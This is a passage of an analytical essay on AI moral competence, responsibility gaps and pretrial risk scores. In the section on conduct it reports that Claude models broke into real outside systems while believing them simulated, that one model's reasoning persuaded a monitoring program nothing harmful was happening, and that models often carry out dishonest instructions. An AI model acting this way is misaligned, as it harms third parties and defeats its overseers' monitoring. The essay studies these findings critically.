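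It is harder to say what these ratings measure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that a casual reader may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah considered long and earnestly. The later study partly addresses this objection by using experts. But even an expert who finds the advice useful learns only that it is useful, and it would be equally useful if the model had pieced it together from a thousand older columns.

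### Performance and competence

In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues distinguished *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. One of the colleagues, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Models have been trained on most of the internet, including the standard moral puzzles and commentary on them, so a correct answer to a famous puzzle may only repeat a familiar verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, meaning that a model can imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

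May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They reused dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Other researchers had marked models' open-ended answers against these checklists, and the models had scored poorly. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison unfair because nobody mentions every relevant point in one answer, so they asked the models to write checklists too.

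| Model | Score for the model's free answers | Philosophers' points that the model's checklist captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

In a wider comparison of eleven models, points found only in the models' checklists also outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. This is strong evidence that models know what bears on a moral question, but the bottom rows make me doubt that it is evidence of much more.

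Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, but its checklist was nearly as complete as GPT-5.4's. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even tiny models are good at this part of moral reasoning, but the task may instead be too easy to separate good reasoners from poor ones. They accept that organising the points into a sound answer is a different task, and Llama was well behind on that.

AI systems can also reach the same moral verdicts as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict about 88% of the time, roughly as often as the human annotators agreed with one another. But the models and the annotators differed in the moral grounds they gave. That doesn't mean the models' grounds were bad, since two judges can have different good reasons for releasing the same defendant.

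### Changing what should not matter

A tester can find out which considerations an answer depends on by changing them one at a time. Suppose a language model recommends releasing the thirty-year-old because the missed hearing fell during a hospital stay. If the tester moves the hearing from Monday to Tuesday, the recommendation should stay the same. If the tester replaces the hospital stay with a fishing trip, the case for release should weaken. A model that merely repeats a familiar verdict might fail either test.

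This kind of test is fairly new. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain that evaluations have mostly checked whether models match human judgements on carefully prepared cases. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add that such cases often point out the morally relevant facts in advance, so the model doesn't have to find them.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distracting material changes which morally relevant features language models identify in a case. The researchers wrote 1,000 short cases with the help of language models and added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the added material. The researchers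 then scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with a maximum of 1. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from two unrelated cases. By this measure, the added material did not change what the listed features were about, though it often changed how many a model listed.

Kilov and colleagues warn that a model could pass their test by producing the same generic list every time. I think their method largely guards against this, because such a model's lists would be as similar for unrelated cases as for related ones. The method would not detect a model that identified the type of case and gave the usual list for that type.

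The emotional stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), where they shifted models' moral judgements by 30% or more in some cases. The two results are compatible, because even a judge who can list every relevant fact may weigh those facts differently when she is in a bad mood.

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer even more than clutter does. Anyone who approves of a plan should say yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on many such pairs in 1.35 million trials. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning first, it favoured the word "no" and the option printed last so strongly that it tended to answer "no" to both questions. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased on this test, but further trials showed that it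 strongly preferred the affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting showed almost none of these effects.

The models' underlying judgement was still fairly stable. When Huang had them rate each option on a scale, the ratings depended much less on wording and mostly agreed with the decisions they stated in free text. A court would therefore learn more from a model's written recommendation than from a yes or no answer.

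In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a more basic property of models' moral judgements, transitivity. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than desecration, it should also judge cruelty worse than desecration. If it instead judges desecration worse than cruelty, it cannot be ranking the three wrongs, however sensible each justification sounds.

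Five models compared violations of different moral principles in twelve sets of choices each. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the violations predicted the model's more likely answer in every pair. In only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2, a single ranking predicted at least 90% of the choices in every pair. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

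Averaging the results hid nearly all of this and made four of the five models appear to share a ranking much like most people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Many published evaluations average in the same way, so some reports of humanlike moral values may describe a ranking that no model used in any single set of choices. However, Wasson and colleagues read each answer before the model had done any reasoning, and Huang's result for Opus 5 suggests that reasoning can help. People's moral choices also change with the order of the options.

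### From judgement to conduct

A model can judge that an action is wrong and still take it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this gap between judgement and action widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the gap between what small open models say a person should do and what they do when playing that person. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works in the office of a hospital whose average emergency wait is thirty-eight minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the wait is under thirty, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on the bonus. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B consistently said to enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

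Across the scenarios Reblitz-Richardson screened for this model, it took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. The model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter, which may explain part of the gap between its judgements and its actions. It can't explain all of it, because the gap was smaller when he removed the pressure from the story.

Three of the five models showed no detectable gap. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 showed one, but another developer's version of the same underlying model did not, so the later stages of training seem to make the difference. Reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced the gap. But in scenarios where obeying a written rule would harm an absent third party, reasoning made OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to obey the rule. It seems to have made them attend more to the rule than to the people rules are supposed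 to protect.

The most serious evidence about conduct comes from real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulated hacking exercise, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet.

A person who sincerely believes that a break-in is simulated thinks there is no victim, so they are not ignoring a moral reason. During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this to explain its behaviour. Its researchers then edited the evidence available to the model and reran it from points within the incident. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was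 unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same outputs one at a time, without the task leading up to them.

Mythos 5 could recognise the relevant fact, but it interpreted the evidence in a way that let it carry on. Semler also requires that an agent be able to change its decision because of such a fact. Mythos 5 largely failed this requirement when harm was likely but not certain, which is when most moral decisions are made. Its stated reason also doesn't seem to have determined its action, since weakening the reason changed the action little.

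Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, and it almost never checked that assumption. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

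In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the lower figure predicts for real settings. The assessment also reports that Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded a monitoring program that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring, which is a reason to worry about relying on a model's explanations.

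### Agency or only reliability?

Most of this evidence is about reliability. Whether or not a model is a moral agent, a hospital needs to know if its recommendation will change when a clerk lists the patients in a different order. Agreement with human verdicts is the least informative about moral agency, since a flow chart can give the same verdicts.

The failures do not rule out agency either. People also give answers that depend on the order of the options, and they persuade themselves that nobody will get hurt. We blame them for it, which would be unfair if self-deception showed that they were not agents. A general failure to respond to reasons would count against a model's agency, but Opus 4.7's response to the clues about authorisation is some evidence that it does not generally fail in this way.

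The experiments most relevant to agency change a reason for acting and observe whether the model's action changes. They suggest that some current models respond to moral reasons in some settings, but less dependably when a task conflicts with those reasons. This is weaker than the consistency Semler requires. The experiments also don't answer Véliz's objection, because a model that passed every test could still feel nothing.

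A court could run a small version of such an experiment by deleting the hospital stay from the thirty-year-old's file and asking the model for a new recommendation. If the model still recommends release, the hospital stay did not decide the recommendation, even if it comes first in the model's page of reasons.

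## Who is responsible when an automated decision does wrong?

Suppose the county replaces its points table with the score imagined earlier, which updates every night based on court attendance. A developer writes the program, a vendor sells it, the county's pretrial agency installs it, and a magistrate signs the orders. Over the winter, the program correctly detects that people with a recent hospital stay on file often miss hearings, which happens because they are still in hospital. It starts putting anyone with such a record in the highest-risk group, a rule that no person wrote. The thirty-year-old defendant went home from hospital weeks ago and would have come to court, but is now in that group, and the magistrate orders a month in jail.

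When a person is needlessly jailed for a month, it seems that someone should be blamed. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that with machines of this kind, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

### The argument from control

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
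2. The makers and operators of a machine have this control only if they can predict what it will do.
3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules it acts by, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict its particular actions.
4. So neither its makers nor its operators are responsible for those actions.
5. Nobody else is responsible for them either, and the machine cannot take the blame itself.
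6. So some harms have nobody responsible for them.

Matthias bases the second step on ordinary appliances. The maker transfers control of a device to its owner by explaining in an operating manual what the device will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. You are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

No manual can specify everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stuck on the thirty-fourth floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The makers may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but they could not have predicted this wait. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors.

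Matthias did not expect people to give such machines up, because he thought that tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis were too complicated for anything simpler. Law and morality would have to deal with the gap instead. (Robert Sparrow later used a similar argument against autonomous weapons.)

The argument doesn't apply to the PSA, because anyone with the points table can work out a score in advance. Whether it applies to a language model is less clear. The model's weights may stay fixed from one defendant to the next, but its makers can find out what it will do only by testing it, and Matthias counts that as a loss of control too.

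### Four parties to one detention

The developer could not have predicted that hospital stays in particular would count against people, but it is now common knowledge that learned scores pick up misleading patterns. A developer can restrict the facts a program learns from, or hold back each update until somebody has examined it. What counts as a good excuse also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an early programmer who released a computer worm (a program that copies itself) as an experiment and found that it spread much faster than expected. Hardly anyone would accept that excuse now.

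The vendor chose to sell the score to a court. Martin (2019), as summarised in the encyclopedia, argues that a company that willingly makes such a sale takes on responsibility for the ethical consequences of the score's biases and its opacity in court, because the company knows how the product was designed.

Matthias may be right that a ninety-floor tower needs a lift system that learns, but the county agency already had a working points table and chose to replace it.

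The magistrate had the file, which gave the discharge date. Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert check every decision, because his example is a cancer-detecting system for remote areas where no expert is available. A courtroom does have an expert, the magistrate, but a magistrate with forty files to get through and no explanation of the score may not be able to check much.

So all four had some control, but none of them chose this result. Whether that is enough depends on what "control" means in the first step. If it means control over the particular outcome, the step is too strong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits somebody, but we still blame the driver because of the earlier decision to drink. Matthias partly admits this in a footnote, saying that the lift's makers might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He calls this "a different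 point", but it is hard to see why the difference should matter to a maker who is being held responsible.

He also says, correctly, that statistics cannot settle who is responsible for a particular error. But an agency can use them to see what it is choosing. By Severson and colleagues' figures, an agency that jailed everyone in New Mexico's highest-risk group to prevent missed hearings would know that nearly half of them would have attended their hearings anyway, though not which ones.

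In some cases everyone will still have taken reasonable care, and Matthias seems right that nobody is to blame for the outcome. But these cases are much rarer than actions by learning machines in general, and they are not new. One of his examples is a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody looks for a culprit, and society absorbs the cost. A wrongful detention is different because a public authority deliberately detains someone, and even a blameless authority seems to owe that person something.

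### Shared blame and the duty to answer

Several people can each do wrong without any one of them doing enough wrong to account for the harm. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients, three of whom died. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a confusing interface and exaggerated claims about reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the investigators found it hard to blame any one person, since any single failure might not have been fatal without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It existed before machine learning, and although it makes blame harder to assign, it does not show that nobody deserves any.

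The Blog of the APA (2023) notes that it is difficult to say what percentage of the blame each party should bear. But blame doesn't have to add up to a hundred per cent. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each is fully to blame. Blame is harder to assign when each party commits only a minor lapse, such as skipping a test or reading a file too quickly. Four such lapses may together put someone in jail for a month without making anyone guilty of a wrong that serious.

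People can also owe an answer without being at fault. According to the encyclopedia, Helen Nissenbaum distinguishes liability from accountability. Under liability, once someone has been found to pay for the harm, the others can go free. Accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome, so all of them have a reason to take care beforehand. (Floridi and Sanders used the word in a much weaker sense, for merely being the source of a harm.) On Nissenbaum's view, the vendor and the agency owe the thirty-year-old an explanation and a corrected score even if both were careful. This seems the best reply to Matthias, because it does not depend on finding a fault that may not exist, though it won't satisfy a defendant who wants someone to blame.

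Berber and Srećković (2023), in *When something goes wrong*, are less hopeful. Before anyone can assign responsibility, somebody has to notice that a decision was wrong, establish whether the model or its data caused the error, decide whether anyone could have foreseen it, and pick out the right people from the many involved. Any of these steps can fail, for instance when the developers know little about courts or the judges know little about machine learning.

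In pretrial detention, assigning responsibility tends to fail at the first step, which is detecting the error. Judges can see that a risk score was wrong when a released defendant misses court, but they get no such evidence about a jailed defendant who would have appeared, because detention prevents the prediction from being tested.

Berber and Srećković also consider informed consent to an automated decision and compensation without proof of fault, two legal remedies that avoid the question of blame. They reject both as too open to abuse. Consent is especially unsuitable for a jailed defendant, who may agree to anything that promises a quicker hearing. They conclude that people should reconsider the drawbacks and benefits of using machine learning for high-stakes decisions. Courts jailed and released people for centuries without such systems, though Matthias thought it unrealistic to do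 without them.

### The wish to blame somebody

A legislature can compensate victims by making vendors pay whether or not they were careless, or by setting up an insurance fund. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), thinks punishment is harder to resolve than compensation. He cites evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want to punish in proportion to guilt. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. Robots can't deserve punishment, and their makers often won't either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. People will therefore want to punish someone when no one deserves it, and Danaher calls this the retribution gap.

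Someone who believes in punishing only the guilty could reply that nothing is missing, since no guilty person has escaped punishment. Danaher accepts this but still expects trouble. The public may blame a scapegoat, or lose trust in courts that never convict anyone. Opponents of retribution may use harms with no culprit to argue that the law should concentrate on preventing harm.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard, as Danaher reports in later work, goes further and denies that there is any responsibility gap. On this view, we can blame a human who is at fault, and if nobody is at fault, it is a mistake to demand blame. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that the debate repeats an older one about how much resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes should matter to a theory of responsibility. Machines have not changed that older debate much, though they may make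 undeserved blame more common.

One way to fill the gap is to hold senior managers responsible for their company's robots, as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops. Managers who knew the rule in advance would have fair warning and a reason to be cautious. Danaher warns that the military precedent includes the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing.

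In practice the blame is more likely to fall on someone junior. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb the impact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her point that the media and the public tend to blame the nearest human operator, such as a pilot or a maintenance worker, who may have had very little control over the system. In the county's case that person is the magistrate who signed the order. The magistrate may deserve some of the blame for not reading the discharge date, but if the magistrate took all of it, the agency would be free to go on using the score.

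Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible such overseers feel. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose a response to each. The screen always listed six responses, but a simulated AI greyed out some that it classed as unsafe, so participants could choose from six, four, two or one, depending on their group. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were on a seven-point scale.

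People with a single option felt less responsible than people in any other group, while having two, four or six options made no detectable difference. Only the single-option group made better decisions than the rest, so in this experiment the AI's help improved decisions only when people had no choice to make. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. The report is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility, because the abstract describes no change but the results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. We therefore cannot tell from this study whether people shifted the responsibility they no longer felt onto the AI.

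People who had been able to choose felt more responsible for the last crash than people who had not, although nobody could have prevented it. Feeling responsible seems to depend on having a choice, even when no option would help. The group given a single option could also reject it, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues worry that designers will add pseudo-choices to keep overseers feeling responsible. If the drone results carry over to courts, a vendor could shift blame for the system's errors onto the magistrate by adding a second option. However, the participants were volunteers in a simulation with no real victims, and people's feelings are poor evidence of how responsible they are.

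Handing a task to a machine can also affect what people ask for. Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that delegating to AI can increase cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, adds that the way people instruct the machine matters and that machines were often more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. If the agency told a clerk to inflate risk scores, the clerk might refuse or call a newspaper. If a program carries out the instruction instead, the agency loses a possible check on its conduct and has no complicit clerk to share the blame.

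### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher later defended some of these gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). The paper starts from choices in which two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other, so any decision leaves a moral stain. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice. People may persuade themselves that one option was clearly right, or they may accept the burden and live with the guilt and blame. They may also hand the choice to somebody else, but then that person suffers. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to.

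A machine does not suffer from making a tragic choice, so delegating the choice to it reduces suffering. But this benefit disappears if people then hold whoever delegated it responsible. Danaher concludes that for some tragic choices we should hold no one responsible. He limits this to reliable systems, and wants people to discuss openly beforehand whether the choice really is tragic.

Flipping a coin would be even cheaper than using an automated system, and many people in the kidney experiments chose to do so. Danaher answers that a coin is suitable only when the competing claims are evenly balanced, but dividing a budget between hospitals requires someone or something to weigh the claims.

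The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises a more difficult objection. He asks why hospital managers who would be responsible for an allocation they made themselves should be less responsible when they have a machine make it. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even when they could not have made it blamelessly themselves, as when two farmers take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. He adds that nobody should be blamed for resolving a true dilemma.

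The second reply weakens Danaher's case for the machine. If conscientious managers deserve no blame for a tragic choice, they can say so without using software. The software adds protection from unfair blame by others and from self-blame, but it protects careless managers equally well. Danaher accepts that bad actors will call a choice tragic to escape responsibility, a practice that other philosophers call agency laundering.

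He also suggests that it can be better for such a system to hide how it weighs the competing claims. The county's score illustrates the problem with this. Deciding how many people to jail in order to prevent one assault may well be tragic, but jailing the thirty-year-old over a finished hospital stay was a mistake, since no competing obligation was at stake. If the system hides its reasons, neither the defendant nor the magistrate can tell whether a decision was a tragic choice or a mistake.

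### Original and derivative decisions

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Lina Alrawashdeh (2023) would restrict what machines decide instead of accepting gaps in responsibility. Alrawashdeh distinguishes original decisions, which require independent thought about what to aim at or what the rules should be, from derivative decisions, which apply an original decision that somebody has already made. For example, a sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones.

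Her main example is a hospital nurse who sorts emergency patients by following guidelines. A woman in her early twenties arrives with chest pain, the guidelines place her low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. The nurse did nothing wrong. If the guidelines were flawed, the responsibility goes back to the people who wrote them. (If they were as good as guidelines can be, perhaps nobody is responsible.)

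Alrawashdeh thinks that computers cannot be moral agents unless they are conscious and can feel, for reasons close to Véliz's. If a computer made an original decision that harmed somebody, the victim would have no wrongdoer to confront. She thinks this matters because saying "you have wronged me" to someone's face can help a victim come to terms with what happened, and because public recognition of an injustice is often the first step towards repairing it. She concludes that only moral agents should make original decisions. Computers may make derivative ones, provided the decisions trace back to a person willing to take responsibility for them.

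Alrawashdeh counts judges' decisions as derivative because judges implement existing law. Her rule might therefore allow software to jail the thirty-year-old, which most people probably wouldn't expect from a view that puts human responsibility first. But the law often leaves open how much risk is too much. Whoever decides that a one-in-three chance of a missed hearing justifies jail is setting that threshold themselves, so the decision is at least partly original. Alrawashdeh accepts that many decisions are partly derivative and partly original.

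The hospital rule is harder to classify. It looks original because no person had decided that a past hospital stay should count towards jailing someone, but the program was only predicting missed hearings, as the agency had asked it to. Her requirement that a person be willing to answer for the decision seems to settle the matter. If the agency agreed in advance to answer for whatever the program learned, it made the original decision, and the defendant has somebody to confront. If nobody agreed to that, the program should not have been making the decision.

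### Could the system answer for itself?

Some philosophers would fill the responsibility gap by holding the machine itself responsible. Tigard suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines, and Christian List compares AI systems to companies and other groups, which we already treat as responsible.

The comparison with companies is of limited help. A company has money to lose and people who mind losing it, yet Danaher observes that after banks were fined over the 2008 financial crisis, much of the public still called for individual bankers to be punished. A risk score owns nothing, so it could pay its victims only if the law gave it a fund. The vendor or the county would have to supply that money, and ordinary insurance could pay victims without treating the score as a person.

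Like a language model that apologises, a robot could draw blame away from the company behind it. Danaher cites one experiment in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it acted more autonomously, and less when it explained what it was doing. In another, people held less human-looking robots less responsible. None of these differences should matter if responsibility depends on whether the robot had the relevant capacities and used them.

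Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. This is a reason against changing the law, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could be a moral agent. If a future language model met Semler's conditions, its guilt would not remove anyone else's, just as a person who hires an assassin is still guilty of murder. The danger is that people would treat blaming the model as enough.

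*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that only humans should count as moral agents in a government office. On their account, public authority is legitimate because a chain of people, up to elected officials, answers for each decision. The chain works because officials can be penalized, and they care about their jobs, their rank and staying out of jail. Software has no career or lifespan to value in this way. Engineers can correct a program more reliably than a fine corrects an official, but someone has to give the engineers a reason to do it.

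Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost. They deny that AI makes such arrangements inevitable, and attribute them to bad design of the technology or the office. But a chain of obedient officials can lose track of responsibility without any software. Schmitz and Bryson describe officials as accepting limits on their discretion in return for carrying little or no blame when they follow the rules. Keeping humans in every post is therefore not enough to prevent ethics sinks.

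Their framework also requires clear and just lines of human accountability, and staff who can verify that the system works correctly. It rules out AI wherever it would weaken an office's ability to carry out the law or provide long-term stability. The county's score fails the verification requirement because the magistrate could not see that a hospital stay had raised it. The county could fix this by showing magistrates what raised each score and by having a named official approve every update before it is used, which would include deciding whether a hospital stay is a reason to jail someone.

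## Are automated decisions more accurate, and do human overrides improve them?

Putting a named official in charge of every update would not by itself give the county a good reason to use the score. The usual reason for using scores is that they predict better than people do, a claim psychologists were testing before courts had computers.

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what someone will do, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts about the person and makes a judgement. In the statistical method, a clerk puts the facts into a formula or looks up the answer in a table. Meehl found between sixteen and twenty usable studies, depending on how strict he was about including them. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the expert or better.

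Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formulas substantially outperformed the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to a summary in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, experts were more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies. In many of the others the two were roughly level, which would still favour the formula in a court where one magistrate has many files to read, because a formula is quicker.

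### The missing outcomes

Pretrial predictions are harder to check than most because no one can observe whether a jailed person would have come to court. The records contain outcomes only for people whom judges released, and judges did not choose them at random. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem; a "label" is the recorded outcome that a program learns to predict. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the same decision-making that the system is supposed to improve.

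Ignoring the problem can make a bad program look good. Suppose judges release people with long records only when something else reassures them, such as a relative in court who offers to drive the defendant to the next hearing. The released people with long records will appear for their hearings fairly often. A program trained on these cases, without data about relatives, will rate a long record as fairly low risk. It will recommend releasing the people whom the judges had good reason to jail.

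Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around this in New York City. They trained a program on several hundred thousand past cases to estimate a defendant's risk from their age, criminal record and current charge. They then used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets.

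A lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are on record, so researchers can have the program pick the 10 riskiest, treat those 10 as jailed, and count the missed hearings among the remaining 80. If fewer hearings were missed than among the strict judge's 80, the program was better at choosing whom to jail. This method doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved. The New York program did better than the stricter judges on this kind of test.

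The paper's best-known results come from a larger simulation, in which the program ranked all the defendants afresh. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear in court fell by about 25%. Alternatively, the court could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The paper calls these failures "crime" as shorthand for what judges were supposed to prevent under New York law. Some of the gain came from the highest-risk defendants. Judges had released nearly half of those the program put in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court.

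This larger simulation does require a guess, because it releases people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. If the judges noticed something worrying that was not in the files, the simulation is too optimistic.

Other evidence suggests that New York's judges were making mistakes. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* Elizabeth Glazer, who directed the mayor's criminal justice office, thought judges were too cautious and set bail for people who would probably have returned to court. The city later built its own tool using data from more than 1.6 million arrests, according to *Algorithm Helps New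 York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*.

However, these results do not show that every program a court might buy predicts better than people. *Psychological AI* discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 undisclosed facts about a defendant. American courts have consulted it in over a million cases, yet its predictions are no more accurate than those of poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

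A simulation also assumes that the court follows the program's recommendations. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, reviews studies of real courts that adopted risk scores. The scores often had a negligible effect on the number of people in jail, and any benefit sometimes began to fade within months, partly because judges often overrule the scores.

### Judges against the score

Overruling the score could improve decisions if judges know things that the score leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The city's score is a points table much like the PSA. Defendants in the highest-risk group for new arrests, about 16% of cases, get a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode the recommendation in 54% of those cases and in 12%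 of the cases where it favoured release.

A judge might override the score because she accepts its estimate but thinks a one-in-three chance of trouble isn't enough to justify jail, or because she thinks this particular defendant is safer than the score suggests. Only the second reason is a disagreement about prediction, which is what Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure. They therefore compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked what would have happened had she released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who is lenient but ranks defendants as the score does would do as well as the score on this test.

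The comparison requires estimating how everyone below a given score would have behaved if released, including the people who were jailed. The researchers again relied on the fact that judges received cases more or less by chance. For each cutoff, they took the defendants who scored below it and plotted each judge's release rate against the share of those released who missed court or were rearrested. They then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100%. Some judges had released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far for low cutoffs.

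By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the score. Misconduct (a missed hearing or a new arrest) was on average 2.4 percentage points higher among the people they released than it would have been if they had followed the score. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be a good deal lower. The study's averages imply roughly the following for every 100 defendants:

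| Who chooses | People released | Cases of misconduct | Rate among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges | 83 | 13.2 | 15.9% |
| The score, at the same release rate | 83 | 11.2 | 13.5% |
| Chance, at the same release rate | 83 | 12.2 | 14.7% |
| Nobody (everyone goes home) | 100 | 14.7 | 14.7% |

The judges did worse than chance because the people they jailed seem to have been less risky than the people they released. If the table is right, the city jailed seventeen people to prevent one or two cases of misconduct. This estimate is rough because the 14.7% comes from the extended line and could easily be off by a point or two.

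Nearly all the judges did worse than the score, but the table shows that following the score would have prevented only about two cases of misconduct per hundred defendants. Whether a gain of that size could justify removing the judge is a moral question.

Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the judges were succeeding at a more specific goal, such as preventing violence. They repeated the analysis with only missed hearings, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the score. They also built a more complex program like the one in the New York study, but it reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 points, so a simple points table could provide most of the benefit.

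A better objection is that these judges had very little chance to learn anything the score didn't account for. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, the judge typically asked no questions, and the public defender offered only cursory information. In that court, the thirty-year-old's hospital stay would have affected the decision only if somebody had put it in the report. The study is good evidence that hurried overrides do harm, but much weaker evidence about overrides by a judge who spends half an hour listening to the defence.

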